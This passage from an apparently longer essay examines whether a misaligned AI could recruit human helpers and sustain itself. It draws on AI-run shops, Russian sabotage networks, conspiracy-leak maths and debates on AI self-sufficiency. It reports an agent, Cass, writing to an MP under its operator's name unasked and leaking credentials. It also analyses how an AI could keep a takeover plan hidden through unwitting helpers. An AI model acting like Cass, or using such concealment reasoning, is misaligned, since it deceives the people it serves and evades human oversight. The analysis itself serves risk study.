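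Accounts of who runs the shop differ. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to consult a human "Board" when it gets stuck. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted on Slashdot, a clerk named Felix described his job as "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. Both accounts can be true if Luna makes most of the purchasing and pricing decisions and Felix handles whatever happens in the room.

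By September 2026, Luna's $100,000 budget had fallen to about $60,000. A reporter for SFGate blamed weak sales and the cost of running the AI. If the budget also covers rent, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the loss. A new shop with human managers might have lost money too.

Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026). The café still passed a Swedish labor inspection (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson says these businesses have no human decision-makers. The dismissal in San Francisco suggests this is an exaggeration, at least for decisions with legal consequences.

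In September, Andon Labs also announced Pion, a system that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phones, browsers and banking. It began as a research preview with a waiting list. If Pion becomes widely used, more agents will have this access, but each will still start with a business that someone else registered.

### Hannah Fry's agent

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called "Cass" fewer resources and less supervision. They built it with OpenClaw, a free framework for AI agents. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes how they gave Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card, and watched it for about two weeks.

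Cass began with errands. Fry and Maginnis asked it to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. It complained to the borough and then, without being asked, wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. A recipient would naturally treat the letter as Fry's, although she had not approved it. Cass also tried to buy 50 paperclips but failed because the website's checks blocked automated buyers. The attempt cost more than $100 in fees for the underlying AI model because, as tapen explains in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, Cass sent its whole chat history to the model with every decision.

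Cass did better at starting a business. It designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how. Fry's team then threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by nine the next morning. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, approached the Science Museum and posted on social media, but sold nothing.

The agent was also easy to trick. Fry joined its chat group from another phone, posing as "George", an engineer Cass wasn't supposed to share anything sensitive with. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to disappear and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass gave up its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. An AI that holds a company's bank login could lose the company's money in the same way, and might be unable to report the theft without revealing that no person had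 been in charge.

### Counting the signatures

None of these businesses had a memberless company behind it. The agents relied on people and companies that already had legal standing.

| What the business needed | Project Vend | Andon Market | Cass's mug shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | A lease the founders signed | None; online only |
| Means of payment | People made the purchases | Andon Labs' card and money | A card from Fry's team |
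| Licenses | None reported | Andon Labs obtained them | None reported |
| Physical work | Andon Labs' and Anthropic's staff | Two full-time clerks, plus contractors | None before a first sale |
| Legally responsible | Anthropic and Andon Labs, presumably | Andon Labs | Fry and her colleagues, presumably |
| Result | Losses, then mostly profitable weeks | Sales but no profit | No sales |

Project Vend needed no new lease because it operated inside two existing companies. Cass's shop needed only someone's accounts and card, but it sold no mugs. Andon Market is the best test of what a separate business requires, since it has its own premises, permanent staff and walk-in customers.

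Two founders signed the shop's lease, but a company can normally authorize one person to sign. That person could also apply for the permits, open the bank account and sign the employment contracts. The company therefore needed only one human signatory, whose name would appear on several documents. The landlord and the two clerks also had to sign, but they needed to know only about the shop.

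## Strangers recruited online for Russian sabotage

The painters and clerks who worked for Luna did lawful jobs for a real company. A hostile AI might also want someone to burn down a building or damage a railway, and Russia's campaign in Europe gives some idea of the results it could get by paying people remotely. Western officials say that since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has paid people, many of them recruited online, to carry out attacks in countries that support Ukraine. Russia's foreign minister rejected the accusation in September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*).

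Russia turned to outsiders partly because it had lost many of its own agents in Europe. European governments have expelled more than 600 since 2018, according to Radio Svoboda's *С 2022 года Кремль провёл в Европе больше 150 гибридных атак*. Dragonfly, a risk firm that Cole cites, estimates that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. In most of these attacks, Russia has been in a position similar to an AI's, able to send money and instructions but with none of its own people at the scene.

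### Incidents and perpetrators

An Associated Press database listed 145 incidents by December 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). A count by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research institute, and the think tank GLOBSEC has 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators up to February 2026 (ICCT, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, 2026). The two organizations include an incident only when they can confidently attribute it to Russia, which often takes until an investigation ends. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but that figure includes repeated drone sightings, and the authorities rarely identified anyone responsible.

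The campaign has continued since. In a November 2026 paper, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) found that arson attacks rose from seven to 14 in the year to September 2026 and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*. Dragonfly reports a 62% increase in "hybrid" attacks, a broader category than sabotage.

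Even the campaign's timing is uncertain. FOX 21's *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* reports that intelligence officials told the Associated Press the campaign calmed noticeably in late 2024 and early 2025, probably because Moscow wanted to please the new Trump administration. The IISS paper, however, describes November 2024 to March 2025 as one of three major waves, with 55 incidents.

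About 95% of the perpetrators whom ICCT and GLOBSEC identified had no formal link to Russian intelligence. The largest group came from former Soviet states and had settled elsewhere in Europe, where they were often in debt or without steady work. About half of all perpetrators traveled to the target country for the attack and then left. Forty-four had a criminal record, and 11 were under 18, the youngest being 16.

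Nearly all of the recruits wanted money, including most of the 26 who clearly supported the Kremlin. Those 26 often received several thousand euros, while most of the travelers received a few hundred. One network of online channels offered people in Britain £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque. These sums are far more than the roughly $25 offered in a typical RentAHuman listing, but still very little for crimes that could bring years in prison.

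Radio Svoboda reports that only 58% of the perpetrators knew who was really directing them. Applied to all 172, that would leave about 70 who did not. Most of these people, though not all, probably knew they were committing a crime. IISS researchers say some recruits may not know what is in a package they transport. Many fall between an unwitting helper and a knowing accomplice, because they knew the act was harmful but not what it was for.

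### Arrests and damage

Nobody has published a reliable arrest rate. *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus* reports that of the first 110 incidents ICCT and GLOBSEC counted, the perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. That would mean about four in five attacks went ahead, but the total excludes plots that collapsed unnoticed.

The later figures suggest that many participants remain unidentified. About 90% of the identified perpetrators acted with at least one other person, so 151 incidents should have involved some 300 people, or fewer if the same people took part in several. The researchers could identify only 172, who were probably less careful than the rest.

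Most of the attacks did little damage. The main exceptions include parcels that caught fire at DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain in 2024. Prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland later charged at least 20 people over that plot, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). In November 2025, explosives went off under a freight train in eastern Poland. Elsewhere on the line, a damaged track and a broken cable stopped a train carrying almost 500 people. Nobody was hurt, but Daily Sabah reports that Poland deployed 10,000 troops to protect its infrastructure.

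ICCT and GLOBSEC say that one of the three Ukrainians involved in the railway attack had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier attempt to blow up a factory, so the attack was not the work of strangers hired for one errand. The IISS paper similarly distinguishes unskilled recruits, by far the largest group, from a growing number of semi-skilled ones who can use explosives. It says Russia reserves the most difficult operations for its own officers. An AI would have no officers to send, so it would have to find people with these skills and keep them willing to work.

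UNB, drawing on the Associated Press investigation, reports that the campaign costs Russia very little but takes up a great deal of European security services' time. It has still not achieved its apparent purpose. Military aid to Ukraine continues, and European defense spending rose by 12.6% in 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. After more than four years, Russia has used ample money and a large supply of recruits to cause disruption, but it has not gained control of anything.

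### The warehouse in Leyton

The best-documented case is a fire in Leyton, east London, on the night of March 20, 2024. It damaged two warehouse units whose occupants shipped aid and Starlink satellite equipment to Ukraine. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe what each person did and knew.

Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, took the job from anonymous online accounts belonging to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization by then under the state's direct control. He passed it to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who brought in his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver. The Russian side dealt only with Earl, and he and his contacts found the other five.

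| Person | Part in the fire | What he knew at the time | Years in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Took the job and arranged it | The client and the reason | 17 |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | That it was arson, but not for whom | 12 |
| Nii Mensah | Made the plan and filmed the fire | That it was arson, but not for whom | 9 |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | That it was arson, but not for whom | Almost 9 |
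| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver and waited in the car | That it was arson, but not for whom | 7 |
| The driver | Drove the others there and back | The jury acquitted him of knowing involvement | None |
| Ashton Evans | None | Knew of the attack beforehand | 9 |

Some of the sentences also cover other crimes. Earl's includes six years for planning attacks on a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair. He also discussed kidnapping their owner, a Russian dissident. Evans, who bought cocaine from Earl, received six years for failing to tell the police what he knew and three for a drug offense. Prosecutors charged an eighth man with failing to disclose information, but the jury acquitted him, according to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS).

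ICCT and GLOBSEC describe "the group led by Dylan Earl" as an example of believers, meaning people who support the Kremlin and usually know whom they are working for. The court's findings fit that description poorly. Only Earl knew about the Russian connection when the fire started, and the judge thought his support for Russia might have been role play and concluded that he acted mainly out of greed.

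#### What the client got

Sixty firefighters put out the fire, which cost about £1.3 million in total. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. If that is true and nobody else was paid, the fire cost about 300 times what the recruiters paid. Reeves said he was to get £8,000. Mensah said he was offered £20,000, but there is no evidence that he received it. Whoever ran the Wagner accounts complained that the work was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee.

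The complaint was fair. Rose dropped a knife at the scene, and investigators linked it to him through DNA. Mensah streamed the fire to Earl by phone, and police recovered the video. Cameras recorded both men at the warehouse. A lorry driver who was in his cab nearby tried to put the fire out, and there were flats five meters from the wall. The fire could easily have killed someone, and Earl's messages about the later plan suggest he would have preferred to avoid deaths.

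Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, Reeves and Mensah the following week, and Rose and Asmena on August 1. The client lost its whole team in less than five months, and the Mayfair attacks never took place. The people behind the Wagner accounts were not caught. The IISS researchers expect this to continue, since arrests can break up a network but are unlikely to deter the people directing it.

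#### Punishment for a purpose they did not know

The judge treated the arson as connected to terrorism for all five convicted men. Reeves's lawyer objected that four of them had not known the arson's purpose. The judge replied that the law requires the crime to have a terrorist purpose but does not require every participant to know of it. She compared the men to a burglar who is paid to steal a locked case and takes a risk on what is inside. The theft is worse, she reasoned, if the case holds medicine for a gravely ill person than if it holds somebody's lunch.

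Ignorance still made a difference in sentencing. The judge increased the sentences of Mensah, Rose and Asmena only moderately for the terrorist connection, and a separate provision on crimes for foreign powers applied only to Earl because it requires knowledge. An Estonian court distinguished even more sharply between two Moldovan cousins who burned the Tallinn restaurant Slava Ukraina in January 2025. The one working for Russian military intelligence received six and a half years. His cousin, who did not know about the connection, received two and a half years, of which he had to serve six months, according to Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?*.

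These rulings qualify Krook's concern that a crime planned by an AI might leave nobody to convict. Someone who commits arson for an unknown client is guilty of arson whoever the client is. Krook's concern still applies to helpers whose own task is lawful.

### The chance that somebody talks

Only one of the six people involved in the fire had to know about Wagner. Each person who knows a plan could expose it, and a simple formula shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of people who know.

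Suppose each person who knows has a chance *p* of exposing the plan in any given year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *N* people do so is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, (1 − *p*)^*N*, and over *t* years it is (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). The chance that at least one person exposes the plan is whatever remains:

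**1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)**

If *p* is, for illustration, 1%, the chance of exposure over one year is about 5% for five people, 63% for 100, and more than 99.9% for 1,000. The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so ten people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as 100 who keep it for one. At 1%, exposure becomes more likely than not after about 69 person-years.

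The Leyton group shows that telling people about a plan exposes it only if one of them will act to stop it. Earl told Evans about the attack in advance. Reeves learned about Wagner afterwards, boasted about it to a close friend and agreed to help with the next job. When Evans read that the police had arrested Earl, he realized he had useful information but still did not come forward. A secret can therefore spread for some time among people who have reasons to avoid the police.

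#### David Grimes's estimate

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate *p* from real cases in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLOS ONE, 2016). He wanted to know whether supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret for as long as their believers claim. For each of three secrets that did come out, he calculated the value of *p* that would have made exposure 50% likely by the time it happened.

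| Case | People assumed | Years | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | About 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | About 4 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | About 245 in a million |

Grimes took the lowest value, which favors the conspirators. He calculated that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would very probably have come out within four years, and that a plot meant to last five years should involve no more than about 2,500 people.

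His original formula, 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)), was slightly different from the one above. He calculated the chance that anyone in the group talks within a year, then used that as the yearly rate of exposures. The two formulas give similar results for small groups, but his gives a lower risk for large ones because the rate can't exceed one exposure a year. With 1,000 people and a *p* of 1%, his gives 63% after a year, while the one above gives more than 99.9%.

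The paper also contained a mathematical error, which readers noticed. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's formula gave a total chance of exposure that fell over time, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. PLOS ONE published a correction the same year. The error does not affect groups of constant size.

Other objections concern the data. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that are still kept makes people look more talkative than they are. But Grimes also counted large parts of each organization's staff, many of whom probably knew nothing, which makes people look less talkative. Nobody can say which error is larger. The date of exposure also depends as much on who is listening as on who is willing to talk. In the Tuskegee case, a health worker named Peter Buxtun complained to his superiors in 1966, but the public learned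 of the study only in 1972, after he had gone to a journalist.

The choice of *p* makes an enormous difference, as the simpler formula shows for one year:

| Yearly chance per person | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 245 in a million (FBI) | 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| 4 in a million (PRISM) | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Someone who knew an AI was trying to take over would probably be far more likely to talk than a National Security Agency employee. The employee works for a lawful government and faces prison for talking, while an accomplice to a takeover might talk out of fear for their family. That favors a figure closer to 1% than to Grimes's, but we have no cases to measure it from.

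The assumption that each person's chance of talking is independent is also doubtful, because accomplices tend to be friends who share the same loyalties and fears. In the extreme case, where 100 people would either all talk or all stay silent, the chance that the plan comes out in a year is 1%, not 63%. Close groups can therefore keep secrets better than the formula suggests. But when one member does talk, or the police find one member's phone, the rest are easier to catch.

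### The Manhattan Project

The usual counterexample is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, yet most of the world learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Most of the workers built or operated plants in Tennessee and Washington State and knew little beyond their own jobs. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

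If all 130,000 had known the purpose for two years, even Grimes's lowest estimate would have given a 65% chance of exposure. Under the illustrative assumption that only one in 100 knew, the chance falls to about 1%. The project thus supports the idea that the risk depends on how many people understand the plan, and that a very large workforce won't necessarily expose it.

The Manhattan Project did not keep its secret from everyone. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who knew exactly what they were building, gave information to the Soviet Union, which had no wish to publish it. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk. In 1942 another physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed from library research, without an informant, that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

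The project also had advantages that a hostile AI would lack. The government could guard whole towns, read workers' mail and ask newspapers to keep quiet. Most workers who wondered what they were making believed it would help win a war they supported, so they had little reason to report their suspicions. They also had nobody obvious to report to, since the authorities were running the project, whereas people who became suspicious of an AI's errands could call the police.

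### Where ignorance protects the plan

In the formula, *N* includes only people who know enough to expose the plan, because a helper who does not know about it cannot confess to it. An AI could in principle employ thousands of unwitting helpers without increasing *N*. This is a strong reason to expect such an AI to rely on ordinary-looking work, as the client in Leyton relied on men who thought they were doing a private job.

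The protection ends if an unwitting helper learns the purpose, which can happen through the news or a police officer, and so becomes one of the *N*. Reeves found out and carried on, but he was already guilty of arson. Somebody who had only accepted a parcel would have much less to lose by reporting it.

Other people may see the pattern even if no helper does. According to Inside Croydon (2025), local police first handled the Leyton fire as an ordinary investigation, then learned of another warehouse with the same Ukrainian owner. Someone had set fire to that warehouse, which was in Spain and belonged to one of the targeted companies, ten days after the London fire. An investigator could connect the two fires even if neither group of arsonists knew about the other. Shipping records similarly exposed Christina Chapman's laptop farm, and even crude screening of job listings can pick out suspicious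 requests.

The formula can include such observers. If *M* banks, platforms, employers or police forces each have a yearly chance *q* of noticing the pattern, the chance of exposure becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*) × (1 − *q*)^(*Mt*). In an invented example, a plan has five knowing accomplices, each with a *p* of 1%, a thousand unwitting helpers, and one bank and one job platform that each have a 20% chance of noticing. The chance of exposure within a year is about 39%, compared with 5% from the accomplices alone. *q* would probably rise with the number of helpers, because every extra payment, delivery or job listing gives the bank and the platform more to notice.

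## The workforce behind data centers, power and chips

A hostile AI would need people who turn up every day, as well as helpers who, like the saboteurs in Europe, do one job and can then disappear. Its computers need electricity, break down and eventually wear out, so it would depend on these workers for as long as it ran on ordinary hardware.

### Inside the data center

OpenAI uses one of the world's largest AI data centers, in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the site's computers can draw 824 megawatts and that its chips have the computing power of about a million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison.

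Estimates of its permanent staff vary widely. Gizmodo reported that the site would employ 57 people. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quoted Crusoe, one of the developers, as expecting more than 100, including technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. Oracle, which owns the chips, claims in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) that its AI sites typically have more than a thousand workers each once they are running.

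The lower figures date from before the site reached its present size, and Oracle's figure includes security and warehouse staff. Oracle also has a reason to promise jobs to the towns where it builds. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a large data center with places where the developer canceled one, and finds only about 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county. If 200 people look after Abilene, each is responsible for the equivalent of 5,000 H100s on average.

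National totals are much larger, partly because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) gives 501,000 data-center workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026), an industry-funded study, counts about a million direct jobs in 2024 and another 4.5 million elsewhere in the economy. The second figure includes jobs that depend on spending by the workers and their families, so it may include a barber near a data center. The Uptime Institute (2020) forecast that data centers worldwide would need nearly 2.3 million full-time staff by 2025, from designers to operators.

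#### How fast the servers fail

If the technicians stopped coming, the computers would fail gradually. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe failures at Meta during the training of AI models on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Training stopped unexpectedly 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and 78% of the interruptions came from hardware. The most common cause was faulty memory attached to the GPU. Software automatically detected and removed many of the bad servers, but 37 interruptions came from subtle calculation errors, which engineers traced to seven machines, sometimes after days of investigation.

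Meta's numbers imply that roughly 5% of servers have a hardware fault each month. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a similar rate at IBM, 2% to 5% a month, and says that only the manufacturer could repair many of the faults. If every fault were permanent and nobody fixed anything, a data center would lose half its servers in a little over a year at 5% a month, and in almost three years at 2%.

Both figures are rough. Restarting a machine clears some hardware faults, so the real decline could be slower. It could also be faster, since Salpekar and colleagues estimate that training on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. That implies almost three times as many faults per GPU, if each server holds the usual eight GPUs. At that rate, half the servers would be out of service in under five months. One broken pump or power unit might also shut down a whole hall long before its chips wore out.

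Hardware faults disrupt training more than they disrupt running a finished model. Conventional training needs every GPU to work at the same time, so a single fault can stop all of them. Each running copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips, and a fault affects only the copies on that machine. Training also puts more strain on the building. Fortune (2026) quotes the head of a power company as saying that half the demand of a gigawatt data center can flicker on and off every few seconds, and reports that these swings are damaging data centers' own equipment. A hostile AI that stopped training and only kept itself running would need less repair work, but would give up its main way of improving.

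Some of the people a misaligned AI would need are not on a site's staff. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where repair times depended mainly on when the outside supplier could service them. Even if everyone on site were loyal to the AI, repairs would still depend on the supplier.

### Power

Losing power crews would affect an AI sooner than losing any other workers. Around 400,000 people work for electricity companies in the United States, but only some of them keep the plants and lines running day to day. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* predicts that electricity would quickly stop flowing without them, because gas and coal plants need a constant supply of fuel. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but a person or an automated system still has to balance the grid's supply and demand.

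Backup equipment would provide power for a short time. Practical Engineering (2022) says that telecommunications sites usually have batteries for four to eight hours, and that data centers often have generators as well. A generator runs until its fuel tank is empty. An AI spread across several data centers could therefore lose the connections between them before it lost the computers.

Nuclear plants would become dangerous without people to run them. Quartz describes how their backup generators would run out of fuel and the cooling water would stop circulating, so that within one to two weeks of the last operator leaving, reactors around the world would probably fail as Fukushima's did. Robots would then have to work around contaminated areas.

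A data center with its own power plant would be less exposed to a failing grid. Crusoe's plan to hire turbine operators shows that the Abilene data center was going to have one. But a gas turbine needs gas from wells and pipelines that other people run, so the data center would still depend on outside workers.

### Chips, machines and mines

Without chip factories, the AI's existing computers would keep working, but it could not replace them or add more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. Its most advanced machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, which has more than 40,000 employees and depends on thousands of suppliers. Losing ASML's engineers would disrupt the factories within weeks or months, as machines needed parts and adjustment, but might not affect a data center for a year or more.

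Mines are even earlier in the supply chain. Chipmakers need extremely pure quartz, much of it from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene closed the mines there for several weeks in 2024, chip factories kept running on existing stocks. Mining companies also supply copper, steel and fuel to the rest of the economy, so nobody can say how many miners work to supply AI.

| Link in the chain | People | Roughly when the AI would feel their absence |
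|---|---|---|
| Data-center staff | Dozens to over 1,000 at a large site | Hours or days if cooling or power fails; months as servers break |
| Power plants and grid | About 400,000 in American electricity companies | Hours to two weeks |
| Transport | Not counted separately for AI | Days for generator fuel; weeks for spare parts |
| Chip factories | Over 80,000 at TSMC | No growth once stocks run out; too few replacements within one to several years |
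| Equipment makers | Over 40,000 at ASML | More than a year, through the chip factories |
| Mines | Not counted separately for AI | Months or longer, depending on stocks |

The estimates in the last column assume that only one group disappears while the others keep working. If every group disappeared at once, the power would fail first and the other failures would hardly matter.

### Why killing everyone could be suicide

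Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argues that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. Heninger points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died today, the power plants would stop, and even if the power stayed on, the GPUs would wear out after five to seven years. A handful of companies in different parts of the world carry out each step in making new GPUs, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

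He acknowledges that a very intelligent AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be sure without trying. If it killed everyone before then, it would be risking its whole future on skills it had never used. Better robots would not remove the problem, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a skilled trade.

Heninger thinks the AI would give itself away if it practiced first, because people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid much more easily than they would detect it lying about its goals. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point in a comment on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars trying to build factories for an army of robots. It would need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers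 would wonder what they were making, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would require a port and an airport first.

Lee's objection is strongest against a factory that makes killer robots. A factory for household robots or spare parts would get its permits and attract no suspicion, and it could be just as useful to an AI trying to maintain itself. Heninger's point about practice has a similar limit. Companies already want AI to run factories and power grids, so a misaligned AI may be able to practice with everyone's approval.

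Finally, Heninger argues that an AI would have a reason to wait only if it cared about surviving. The usual argument for why an AI would seek power implies that it would care, because it assumes the AI has long-term goals, which it would need to survive to pursue. Heninger accepts that an AI might still destroy itself along with everyone else, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims. An AI that badly misjudged its own abilities could also do this by accident.

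#### Salvaged parts and stockpiles

A commenter on Heninger's post complained that he had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious ways to reduce it. The most common suggestion is to salvage the enormous numbers of chips, cars and solar panels that a dead civilization would leave behind. The panels last 25 to 30 years. In the simplest version, one server on a roof with solar panels controls one robot, which builds a second from car parts. The two then build two more, and so on.

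Critics reply that each robot would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, and that the original would wear out in the process. With a single robot, one fall could end the project. A thousand robots from a warehouse would be a far better start, since they could repair one another.

A stockpile of chips could last an AI for years, because it could survive with a small share of today's computers. Suppose it needed the equivalent of 10,000 H100s to run itself and its robots, and could draw on the million at Abilene. At a failure rate of 5% a month, it would take about seven and a half years to get down to 10,000. At 2%, it would take 19 years. Heninger's limit of five to seven years could shorten the longer period, but chips kept switched off until needed would probably last longer.

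The salvage argument therefore weakens Heninger's claim that the AI would soon stop running, provided the AI has working robots and a power source on the first day. It explains much less convincingly how the AI would make new chips. Supporters suggest that the AI could use simpler methods, such as drawing circuits with an electron beam, which is too slow for chipmakers that have to compete on price. That may be possible, but nobody has shown that a few salvaged machines could do it. A patient AI would do better to wait until people had built the robots and factories for it.

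### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in so many ways that they can't settle whether it has arrived. AI systems would meet her test only if they could keep multiplying indefinitely after every human had died.

She describes the work in three stages. First, the AI systems would have to keep themselves running by repairing power lines, buildings and machines. Then they would have to multiply, which they could do for a while by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more chips and so more quartz, silicon wafers, factories and power plants. Finally, to keep growing, they would have to find new materials and sources of energy and survive dangers such as solar storms that damage electrical equipment. Heninger's argument mostly concerns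 the first stage and the replacement of worn-out chips, so an AI could overcome his objection well before it met Cotra's full definition.

An AI with all the necessary abilities could still fail the test if people had not given it the robots and factories. Cotra thinks AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers would compete to automate, and that regulation, habit and physical obstacles would delay them by no more than a couple of years once the abilities existed.

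She forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether it has arrived, because a few people will still be doing odd jobs in a mostly automated industry and it will be unclear whether they could be replaced.

### A thousand people with earpieces

Cotra defended the forecast against Lee in their June 2026 debate in Asterisk. Lee gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10% to 20%.

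Cotra then asked about an easier target: whether about a thousand people with no special skills could sustain an AI population if they wore cameras and earpieces and the AI told them what to do. In her scenario, millions of robots would do nearly all the physical work, and the people would handle what was left, like the workers in highly automated factories who move things from one machine to another.

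Lee agreed that an AI could direct willing people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hoped people would not put up with it. But he thought the AI would need tens of millions of people. When Cotra pressed him, he became less sure and said the number could be millions or even hundreds of millions, but he would not accept thousands. He added that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use a thousand unreliable robots and keep repairing them, so it wouldn't need people at all.

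Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, though neither had a detailed count. They disagree much more about how fast that number will fall.

#### Hands and repairs

Humanoid robots already exist, but Cotra and Lee disagree about why they are not more useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the robots' intelligence, in which case better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing.

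He is at least as concerned about reliability. A person can work for decades and heals from a cut finger, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He compares humanoids with Starship's small delivery robots, which he saw working well at George Mason University six years earlier. He had expected the delivery robots to spread everywhere, but they haven't, perhaps because of maintenance costs.

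Cotra asked whether people should simply extend the trend if production of good humanoids doubled every year. If companies made 10,000 in the first year and kept doubling production, they would have made ten million in total by the tenth year, which is on her schedule. But if each robot lasted only a week, companies would have to make about 520 million a year to keep ten million working, a rate they would not reach until the seventeenth year. Lee's point about repairs could therefore add seven years to the forecast even if factories kept doubling their output, which few industries manage for so long.

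#### What chip workers know

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning.

Cotra answers that companies will probably have trained AI on this work before then, because automating it is profitable. Cotra adds that future AI may be better at learning unfamiliar jobs, so it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions whether automating the work is profitable, arguing that factories have probably automated their routine tasks already and that the remaining staff are there to fix machines when something unusual happens.

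The biology trial offers a little evidence for Lee, since most participants failed despite having written guidance and AI advice. But they were beginners working for eight weeks. An AI that could share what it learned among thousands of robots might progress much faster, if it had enough working factories for trial and error.

#### One person at every mine

Lee argues that an AI would need people in many different places. If it needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Robots might do 99% of the work at each place, but a person would have to be there for the remaining 1%.

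Reducing the hours of work does not reduce the number of people needed by the same proportion. Suppose 30 million people do the work now and robots take over 99% of it. The remaining hours would fill 300,000 full-time jobs. But if there are a million separate sites and each needs somebody on call, the AI needs a million people, most of whom will be waiting around. It could instead send a few traveling repair crews and accept long delays, as many companies do with their remote equipment. Lee doesn't consider that option, which would reduce his number considerably.

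Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered jobs, much as AI models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Lee thinks specialized machines will stay cheaper for most tasks, and that people will do the work those machines don't cover.

#### Doing without the industry

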